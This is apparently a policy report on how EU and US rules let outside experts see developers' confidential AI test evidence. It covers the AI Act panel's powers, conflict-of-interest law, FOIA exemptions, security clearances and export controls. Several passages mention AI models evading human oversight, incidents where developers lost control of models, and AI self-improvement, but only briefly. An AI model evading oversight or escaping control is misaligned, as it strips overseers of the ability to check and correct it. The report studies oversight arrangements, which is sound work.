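Under Article 92, the AI Office can have the model itself tested, but must consult the Board first. It may do this if documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

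The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), hereafter the evaluation regulation, sets out rules for applying Article 92. Under these rules, the Commission may request access to the model's weights, which Article 92 does not mention, and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also request the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

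A panel member could therefore get access to the weights, but only if the Commission appointed her to an evaluation and decided that the evaluation required them. As a rapporteur, she can obtain documents and information, but a frontier model's weights are hard to describe as either. Even in an evaluation, "access to model weights" might mean running experiments on the developer's servers without receiving a copy.

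A developer could argue in court that the Commission may not add weights to the Act's list, which does not mention them. But the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, supported the draft's broad access powers as a clarification of the Act. CMS, a law firm, told developers that the draft covered weights and hosting infrastructure, and advised them to prepare.

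| | Document request | Qualified alert | Article 92 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The rapporteur, with authorisation from 20 of 60 members | 31 of 60 members | The AI Office, after consulting the Board |
| Who decides what follows | The AI Office and the Commission | The AI Office | The Commission |
| What it can open to experts | Unpublished documents and information | Nothing by itself | The model, through an interface, source code or possibly the weights |
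| Which experts | The rapporteur and two contributors | None, though three members advise on any measures that follow | Those whom the Commission appoints, from the panel or elsewhere |

### A member who also has a contract with a developer

The panel regulation says that members may not be employees of a provider, or in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) dropped that qualification and ruled out any contractual relationship with a provider, such as paid work testing its models, from the moment of application.

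Read literally, the call would exclude almost everybody, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider. The Act's definition of a provider also includes public bodies, so a university that offers its own AI tool may be one, and most of the panel's members work in academia. The regulation's qualified version should prevail, because the regulation is binding law and the call is an invitation to apply under it. The paid tester would be excluded under both versions because her income could obviously affect her independence, so she would have to give up one of her two roles.

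Unpaid work is harder to judge. Wijk worked on the Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI's offices, under terms that OpenAI had agreed to. Whether this put him in a contractual relationship with a provider depends partly on whether he signed those terms himself or METR signed them for its staff. Panel members also complete a declaration of interests, which covers the past five years and includes non-monetary support to the research body they belong to. That would seem to include the free use of models that METR has accepted. The Commission publishes these declarations.

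The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, among other specialists, to help it spot signs of AI models evading human oversight. One organisation can thus work with a developer at the developer's invitation and for the Commission under contract, while one of its employees sits on the panel. This overlap is not evidence of bias. Few people learn to read a frontier developer's test records without having worked with one, so excluding everyone who has would leave the panel with less of the experience it needs to interpret the documents.

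The Commission can also keep a member off tasks that concern a particular company without dismissing them, because it takes conflicts of interest into account when it appoints a rapporteur. For evaluations, its rules also require it to consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, personnel or resources. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission decides.

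None of this resolves a conflict between two duties of secrecy. A member might know, from earlier work under an NDA, that a developer's answer to the panel is incomplete, but be barred from telling the panel. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published allow an assessor to disclose what a law requires, but the AI Act does not clearly require a panel member to volunteer what she learned elsewhere. Even wording a request to cover a missing document might breach her contract.

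### An opinion whose decisive evidence stays secret

Suppose the rapporteur in the cyber example gets the transcripts and finds that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes, often while the model was making progress. The panel then advises the AI Office not to rely on the developer's score. The panel regulation requires the panel's opinions to be published, except where this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

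The regulation does not specify whether the exception covers a whole opinion or only the sensitive passages. The call for applicants ties exceptions to the EU's law on public access to documents, which requires the release of any parts that do not need protection, so the better reading is that only the sensitive passages can be withheld. But if the developer persuades the Commission that its test procedure is a trade secret, the public version could include the finding that the score is unreliable with the reason blacked out.

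The AI Office could still act on the opinion because it has the documents, and the developer could dispute it because the transcripts are its own. If the Commission then proposed a fine, it would have to give the developer every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets removed, though the developer has no right to the panel's internal papers. Customers, other governments, independent researchers and the 57 panel members who had not read the transcripts would be unable to check the opinion. They would be in much the same position as readers of METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic.

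The panel could make such an opinion more useful without revealing the transcripts by publishing which kinds of record it asked for and received, how confident it was, and whether its conclusion rested mainly on the withheld evidence. Requiring the developer to justify the secrecy would be a stronger remedy. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the evaluation regulation lets the Commission require a company to substantiate each claim of confidentiality, supply a version that can be shown to others and briefly describe what it removed. The Commission can also disclose information if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The panel regulation contains no such procedure for opinions, and it doesn't list qualified alerts among the things the panel's secretariat must publish.

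### Whether the restrictions are too tight

The main argument for so many restrictions is that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. As a hypothetical example, if each reader had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a file, through carelessness or a hacked computer, the chance of a leak would be about 3 per cent with three readers and about 45 per cent with 60. Some files would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a list of the known weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A leak would also give developers a reason to fight the next request in court. The necessity test prevents members from browsing through a company's files out of curiosity or to benefit a rival.

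Critics can reply that this arrangement wastes most of the panel's expertise. The Commission recruited specialists in biological weapons, information security, the measurement of computing power and other subjects, and three readers cannot cover them all. A biologist among the other 57 might recognise a flaw that the rapporteur missed, but the rapporteur may not be allowed to describe the experiment to her in enough detail. Much of the panel's work, such as designing tests and templates, doesn't require confidential information. But most members would have to advise on whether a developer's claim is true without seeing the evidence, or repeat what three colleagues had told them.

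The procedure also fits badly with how reviewers have found errors in practice. METR's most useful discoveries about Anthropic's reports came from follow-up questions, but the panel regulation has no quicker procedure for these. Read strictly, it requires the rapporteur to go back to 20 colleagues and then wait up to two weeks for the AI Office before the developer's time to respond begins. The rapporteur could try to anticipate follow-up questions in the first request, but a longer request makes it harder to show that every item is necessary. Alternatively, the AI Office could ask the questions itself, since it can demand information to check compliance without a panel vote. The panel would then depend on the AI Office to pass on the answers.

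The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit who reads the documents, but a weaker reason to require 20 members to approve a request for documents that 17 of them will never see. Their approval may screen out frivolous requests, but the AI Office would reject those anyway. Security also does not require exactly three readers. When a company faces a fine, the European Commission's rules let a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company read nearly the whole file without redactions, if necessary on the Commission's premises. They may not pass on what they read, even to their client. The Commission could offer similar terms to the panel members whose expertise a task requires. This would address the problem of the missing biologist at a much smaller risk than opening the file to all 60 members.

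### Use of the powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not link either set to a request from the panel, and the AI Office can check compliance without such a request.

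In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission was studying an incident report it had received from OpenAI about the company's agents, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, model monitoring, and the possibility of AI systems improving themselves.

As of early November 2026, there was no public record of a document request by the panel, a qualified alert or an Article 92 evaluation. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not used its powers, because the secretariat does not have to publish requests or alerts, and the AI Office reports its decisions on requests to the Board, not to the public.

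## Special government employee status in the United States

A US federal agency that wants an outside expert's judgment on an AI model can appoint the expert as a special government employee (SGE). Congress created this status in 1962 so that agencies could use part-time specialists who kept their other jobs. The status determines which conflict-of-interest and secrecy rules apply to the expert, but it does not oblige any company to show the expert anything. No American panel of outside experts has the EU panel's legal route to developers' documents.

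### Who counts as an SGE

Under 18 U.S.C. 202(a), a special government employee (SGE) is someone the government appoints to temporary duties, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. An SGE may work full-time for a few months or occasionally throughout the year. Regular employees have no such limit but face stricter rules about outside pay and clients. Contractors sell the agency a service and are not employees.

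A representative sits on an advisory committee to speak for an outside group, such as a trade association. The US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guide *Advisory Committee Members* explains that representatives are not government employees, while a special government employee (SGE) on the same committee gives her own best judgment on the government's behalf and should be free of conflicts of interest.

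According to OGE, Congress's audit office found that some agencies thought they could appoint members as representatives of technical fields such as biology and toxicology. OGE rejected this reading because a representative must speak for a group with a stake in the matter. An agency therefore cannot avoid the conflict-of-interest rules by appointing a computer scientist as a representative of machine learning.

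An adviser who works two days a week works 104 days a year, within the limit. At three days a week she would work 156, and the agency would have to appoint her as a regular employee. Agencies generally count part of a day as a whole day, so an adviser who attends frequent short meetings can reach the limit quickly. METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, spanned 57 weekdays. One SGE could do two assessments of that length in a year but not three.

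An agency applies the 130-day limit by estimating in good faith, when it appoints an adviser, how many days she will work over the next 365. If an emergency pushes her total to 140, she remains a special government employee until that period ends, but the agency must reconsider whether she qualifies before reappointing her. An agency that expects her to work 156 days but records an estimate of 130 is breaking the rule, though outsiders would find this hard to prove without her timesheets.

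### Conflicts, disclosure and secrecy

The main conflict-of-interest rule, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law that expressly covers SGEs. An SGE may not participate personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect her own finances, those of her spouse, minor children or outside employer, or those of a company with which she is negotiating for a job. A particular matter concerns specific parties or an identifiable class, such as the developers of frontier models, and does not include broad policy affecting the whole economy. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

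Agencies can waive the rule, and OGE's *Special Government Employees* mentions special waiver provisions for people with this status. The official who appoints an advisory committee member can grant her a waiver by certifying in writing, after reading her financial disclosure, that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. The ordinary waiver is harder to justify because the official must find her interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Anyone can ask for a copy of either kind of waiver, although the agency may remove confidential details. OGE's regulations also exempt small holdings, including up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of the companies directly involved in a matter.

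Most SGEs on advisory committees file a confidential disclosure form that lists their investments, outside positions and sources of income. The form does not require amounts, so an ethics official must ask the filer what the shares are worth before applying the $15,000 exemption.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose confidential business information learned on the job, unless the disclosure is authorised by law. It covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" as well as its trade secrets, so it would probably cover unpublished test results. An SGE who leaks them risks a fine and up to a year in prison, and the government must remove her from her position. This is a stronger deterrent than in the EU panel's regulation, where the only stated penalty is dismissal. But the Act applies to a person "being"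 an officer or employee, and it is less clear whether it covers someone who discloses information after her appointment ends. An agency that wants certainty can have her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

*Selected Employee Categories*, another ethics guide, says that executive branch ethics provisions generally do not apply to representatives or independent contractors. The Trade Secrets Act does not name these groups, but other statutes extend similar duties to contractors in some programmes.

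| Rule | SGE | Representative | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest (section 208) | Applies, with waivers | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Federal financial disclosure | Applies, usually in confidence | Does not apply | Only if the contract requires something similar |
| Trade Secrets Act (section 1905) | Applies | Probably does not apply | Generally does not apply |
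| Other duties of secrecy | Ethics rules, any agreement she signs, general trade-secret law | Any agreement she signs, general trade-secret law | The contract, general trade-secret law |

A developer deciding whether to show its evidence to a government committee therefore has a reason to prefer members who are SGEs over representatives. A representative may also work for one of the developer's competitors.

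### How a committee could see test results in closed session

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups that an agency sets up to get collective advice from people outside the government. By default, the public can attend a committee's meetings and inspect the papers it receives. That would deter developers from handing over confidential files, but the Act has exceptions for confidential information.

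Suppose the Commerce Department sets up a committee on AI testing, and a developer agrees to let the committee read transcripts of the developer's cyberattack tests. The department appoints the technical members as SGEs and checks their disclosures. The developer marks the transcripts confidential. The head of the department, or a delegate, then states in writing that the committee may close part of its meeting because that part will cover trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The department announces the meeting in the *Federal Register*, normally at least 15 days ahead, and gives the reason for closing that part. Representatives leave during the closed part unless the developer has agreed to let them stay. A federal official attends the whole meeting, and the committee keeps detailed minutes.

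A rival company or a journalist could later request the transcripts under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The exemption only permits agencies to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids them to release information that the exemption covers. The department would therefore probably have to refuse the request. It would still have to release any parts of the minutes that it could separate from the secrets. A committee that holds closed meetings must also publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

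This procedure is slow, and agencies can lawfully avoid it. The Act does not apply when an official consults experts one at a time and does not ask for a joint recommendation. An agency could therefore appoint three SGEs, show each the transcripts and ask for separate opinions. It would get advice sooner, but the public might never learn that it had consulted them. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and not directly to the agency, also generally don't have to meet in public.

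Even the full procedure depends on the developer's consent, because neither SGE status nor the Advisory Committee Act gives a committee the power to demand a company's records. If the developer had refused to share the transcripts, the members could still have met in closed session, but they would have had no confidential material to discuss.

### What CAISI receives from developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), holds the government's main testing agreements with developers. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024, and reports that CAISI has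 since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so CAISI's testers have had something close to the "helpful-only" access described earlier. The announcement also mentions information sharing, but does not specify whether this includes training records or the developers' own test reports.

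Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. NIST does not mention outside advisers. An SGE is legally a government employee, so an agreement that admits "government evaluators" might admit her, while it would probably exclude a representative or a contractor. But a developer could instead have insisted on named staff or on permission for each new reader. Her status would help only if the agreement referred to it.

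Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (*Federal Register*, 2026), set out a second route in June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, subject to terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. This maximum is about 21 working days, close to the EU Code's minimum of 20. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

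Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it lets agencies bring in expert advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency helps set the standard for these models and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. However, their staff are contractors, so the government would have to use contracts to impose many of the duties that special government employees have by law.

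Outsiders already help CAISI in ways that require little or no confidential evidence. Members of a NIST consortium commented on its guidance for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Scale AI, working with CAISI under a research agreement, built a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models answered most questions even when they identified the answer as open to misuse. Scale, the outside organisation, kept the questions confidential so that they would not enter models' training data.

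Advisers who did see CAISI's evidence might have little influence on what the public learns. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, though others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. An SGE who disagreed with how officials used her findings could tell them so, but the Trade Secrets Act would limit what she could tell anyone else about the evidence.

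### Comparison with drug advisory committees

For decades, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used outside committees to judge new medicines. Most voting members are special government employees (SGEs). They read an analysis of a company's trials, which often includes unpublished results, and usually discuss it in public. The FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. Under its committee rules, a non-voting industry representative may see those secrets only if the agency has also appointed them as an SGE.

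The FDA's experts have much the same legal status as an AI adviser at the Commerce Department would have. They see far more because a company must submit its trial results and get the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States, so the FDA already holds the evidence when it calls a committee meeting. CAISI has to negotiate for its evidence, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims the kind of licensing that gives the FDA its leverage. If Congress wanted AI advisers to see as much as drug advisers do, it would have to change what developers must submit, but it could do so without changing the advisers' status.

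The comparison is limited because a developer can change a model after release, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. The FDA also has detailed rules on what a trial must show, while experts still disagree about which tests would show that an AI model is safe. Mandatory test results would therefore be less informative for AI than for drugs until the tests improve, though advisers could at least see which tests the developer had run.

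### Experts with a stake in a developer

A security researcher might be one of the few people able to tell whether a cyberattack test was too easy. If she owns $40,000 in shares of the developer whose results the committee will examine, Section 208 bars her from that discussion, because her holding is too large for the $15,000 exemption. If the developer is a private company, the exemption does not apply, however few shares she has.

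She could sell the shares, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and an SGE does not qualify for the tax deferral available to regular employees who sell assets to comply with ethics rules. She could also stay out of this discussion and advise only on other companies, but if they compete with the developer, their results may also affect the value of her shares. Otherwise, she would need a waiver from the official who appointed her.

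The position is less clear if she consults for the developer but owns no shares. Section 208 automatically treats an employer's interests as hers, but not those of a client she works for as an independent consultant. Section 208 would still apply if the committee's advice would affect her own fees. Under separate ethics rules, she should also stay out of a matter involving a recent client if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless the agency authorises her to take part.

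SGE status may also restrict an adviser's private work. Under 18 U.S.C. 205 (GovInfo), an SGE may not act for a client before the government in a matter with specific parties if she worked on it as an official. Once she has served in a department for more than 60 days in the past year, the ban covers every such matter pending in that department. Section 203 (GovInfo) has a matching rule on payment for such work. A researcher who did two 57-day assessments for the Commerce Department would pass 60 days early in the second, and could then no longer represent a developer in its negotiations with CAISI. She could still advise the company privately on technical questions, so these rules wouldn't remove the financial tie that might bias her.

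Whether to grant the waiver depends on how scarce her knowledge is. An official who asked three other qualified people and found them all unavailable has a better case for granting it than one who appointed the best-known expert. Secrecy is a reason for more caution, because outside experts cannot check her reasoning and discount any bias. Only her fellow members can, and they may depend on her for the part they understand least. A sensible compromise would be to let her explain the tests and answer questions, then leave before the others decide what to recommend. The waiver would have to allow this, since explaining the evidence could count as taking part in the matter.

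The president's science advisers are a more extreme case. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the council's first 13 members in March. By Scientific American's count, all but one were leading technology executives. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies both build frontier models. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found that every member, including the one academic, had a financial interest in AI.

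The White House told the Associated Press that Trump has since asked this council for a report on AI's risks. If the members are SGEs, section 208 applies to them, but a general report on risk may be too broad to count as a particular matter. If they are representatives, section 208 does not apply. Either way, the law might not prevent them from advising on risks that their own companies create. If the council asked a developer for its unpublished test results, the developer would have good reason to refuse, since Zuckerberg and Brin lead or own large parts of its competitors.

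The administration may yet use different advisers. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested having outside auditors report to a company's board, while officials kept the power to check compliance and pursue enforcement. Auditors hired by the companies would not be SGEs, so section 208 and the Trade Secrets Act would not apply to them unless Congress extended those laws. Their contracts with the companies would determine most of what they could see and disclose.

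## Security clearances and classified assessments

A special government employee who joins a committee on AI testing cannot read classified documents without a security clearance, which the agency decides on separately from her appointment. Clearances have become more important for advising on AI since June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to use classified tests to measure models' cyberattack abilities.

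### Three conditions in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets a person see classified information if an agency has found her eligible, she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and she has a need to know.

An agency vets an adviser to decide whether she is eligible for a clearance. She completes a long questionnaire about her foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check her answers and, for the higher clearance levels, interview people who know her. Information is classified as Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Some intelligence is also divided into compartments, each of which requires further approval.

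A cleared adviser's nondisclosure agreement binds her for life. If she breaks it, the government can sue her for whatever she earned from the disclosure, and it can prosecute some leaks as crimes.

An adviser has a need to know only if she requires the information for a particular government task. If she holds a Top Secret clearance for work on missile defence, she cannot ask to read AI test results just because they interest her. This may be the hardest condition for outside experts to meet, since an agency that does not want a second opinion can decline to give them the task.

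### The British equivalents

Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. An adviser normally needs a Security Check for regular access to Secret material and Developed Vetting for Top Secret. Developed Vetting includes a detailed interview about her private life and finances. She cannot apply on her own in either country, because an organisation has to sponsor her. British departments also apply a need-to-know rule.

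The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to people whether or not they have signed it. Members of the intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without authority. For other officials and for government contractors, prosecutors generally have to show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence for either group is two years in prison. An outside expert whom the AI Security Institute pays for advice would probably count as a contractor. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords confirmed that a defendant cannot argue that a disclosure was in the public interest.

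### What a clearance opens

Under the US executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. A developer's weights and training methods normally meet none of these tests. They are trade secrets, and the developer decides who sees them. A clearance can therefore let an adviser see the government's assessment of a model, but not the company's files.

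| Material | Usual protection | Who can show it to an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training methods and internal test results held by the developer | Trade-secret law and contracts | The developer |
| The same results after the developer has given them to an agency | The Trade Secrets Act and the terms of the agreement | The agency, within those terms |
| The government's classified test questions and thresholds | Classification | The agency responsible for them |
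| The government's classified assessment of a model | Classification, plus trade-secret protection for details from the developer | The agency, possibly with the developer's consent |

Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts most information about their design from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A model's answer about weapon design, stored on a private server, could in principle be restricted as soon as the model wrote it, though courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this against private citizens.

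### Where state secrets and company secrets meet

A developer cannot easily write its own test of whether its model could help someone build a nuclear device, because the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds expert is largely classified. Government specialists with security clearances can question the model in a secure setting and score its answers.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration described an arrangement of this kind in 2025. The agency's specialists tested Claude, then wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The company could act on what the specialists knew without learning why each item was on the list, but it had to trust that the list was right.

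Executive Order 14409 set up a formal process for assessing models' cyberattack capabilities. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This wording allows officials to share the results with outside experts but doesn't require them to.

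A government file on a frontier model could contain both classified information and company secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned companies that taking part might expose them to more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of adversarial testing. It also noted that attackers may target federal systems that hold such details. To read the whole file, an adviser would need both a clearance and permission to see the company's information. With only a clearance, she might learn which attacks the government tried but not how the developer had trained the model. An embedded evaluator without a clearance could have thousands of the company's transcripts but not know where the government had set its threshold.

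The same problem arises when agencies use a model for classified work. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days after the order, directed defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to work with industry on security, which could include joint testing. If a model misbehaves on a classified network, the prompts and answers will usually be classified. The developer might then need cleared employees to investigate the failure, and an uncleared adviser reviewing the company's incident records would not see the case.

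### The White House's unpublished review framework

Officials finished the order's voluntary framework for early access to covered models by the 1 August 2026 deadline but have not published it.

Few people have seen the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta, Nvidia and other companies joined them in discussions with officials in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the framework covers proprietary models but not open ones. Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the conversation. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August whether independent experts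 would take part, but officials have published no answer.

A lawsuit has brought out a little more. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding everything it had found, 30 documents with 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the index that came with the reply:

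- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- Another 28 documents are messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. They name the "trusted partners" that officials had approved for early access to a covered model.
- The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework.

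The dates suggest that officials began approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still approving them in September. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, so the companies seem to have had a large part in proposing who got early access. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for partner status, and wants NIST to publish some.

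In its defence, the White House says that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Campus Technology accepts some of this, because a detailed test of offensive abilities could help malicious actors improve their own systems. A columnist for Semafor argued that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what models will soon be able to do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private in any case.

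These are good reasons to hide the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to hide the procedure, such as who reviews a model and how a developer can contest the result. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials were "going to broadcast them to everyone", which implied that at least some of the material was unclassified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Act, which covers only classified information. Officials may have classified it in between, or only some passages may be classified. But the government also claims that it cannot release any part of the documents, which is hard to believe because the order has already made the framework's outline public. The government also relies on Exemption 5, which mostly protects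 advice given before a decision and so is a poor fit for a finished policy, though it also covers presidential communications.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) criticized the framework's secrecy. Its 28 signatories included the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but insisted on seeing the standards, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to read it before writing a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the situation to banking, where auditors outside the banks have to understand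 how regulators define a violation. This objection applies most closely to outside advisers, who cannot judge whether officials applied a standard correctly if they don't know the standard.

Allen (2026) claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order Trump signed does not give it that power, but Campus Technology points out that the government can press developers in other ways, including procurement, research funding and export controls. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

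By early December 2026 there was no published version and no reported ruling on the October refusal. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration has meanwhile turned to a separate one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House says the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Those auditors will see company records under contract, but the published terms do not give them the government's classified assessments.

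### Foreign experts and export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing the technology or explaining it in conversation counts as a release. Permanent residents and people with refugee status are not foreign persons under these rules.

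On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote to Anthropic about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

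During those 18 days, a British government tester would have needed a licence to examine either model, whatever her clearance at home. So would an Indian citizen on a temporary visa working for an evaluator in San Francisco. The letter controlled access to the models themselves, so they would have needed a licence even to send harmless prompts.

The withdrawal applied only to those two models, and Commerce could send a similar letter about another. Homeland Security News Wire argues that even without a letter, a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology, and testing its chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities might release that technology to whoever runs the test. A cautious developer could therefore keep foreign experts away from the tests where outside scrutiny matters most. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that the government publish a risk-based framework for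 vetting foreign staff, and notes that the June memorandum already says agencies may offer companies help with vetting.

Clearances have different citizenship rules. An American agency cannot give a foreign citizen a full clearance, but it can give one with rare expertise limited access for a specific project. The table applies if the developer is willing to show the model and a letter like the one of 12 June is in force, with the usual definition of a foreign person.

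| Expert | The US government's classified assessment | The developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen without a clearance | Not until an agency has vetted her | Yes |
| Permanent resident of the US | Only with rare, limited access | Yes |
| British citizen with Developed Vetting | Only if Washington agrees to share it | Only with a licence |

### Whether to clear more advisers

Advisers with security clearances can learn about threats that other advisers cannot. If a developer's test shows that its model can exploit a flaw in industrial control software, an uncleared expert might rate this as moderately serious. A cleared expert might know that a foreign intelligence service is looking for the same flaw, or that power stations have already fixed it, and could advise the government to treat the result differently. Without cleared outsiders, agencies would have to check their own classified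 work. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the National Security Agency already does this.

Vetting often takes months, far longer than the framework's 30-day limit on early access. An agency that starts looking for experts when the model arrives can use only those who already hold clearances. It could avoid this by clearing a reserve of specialists in advance, as long as it expected to have work for them.

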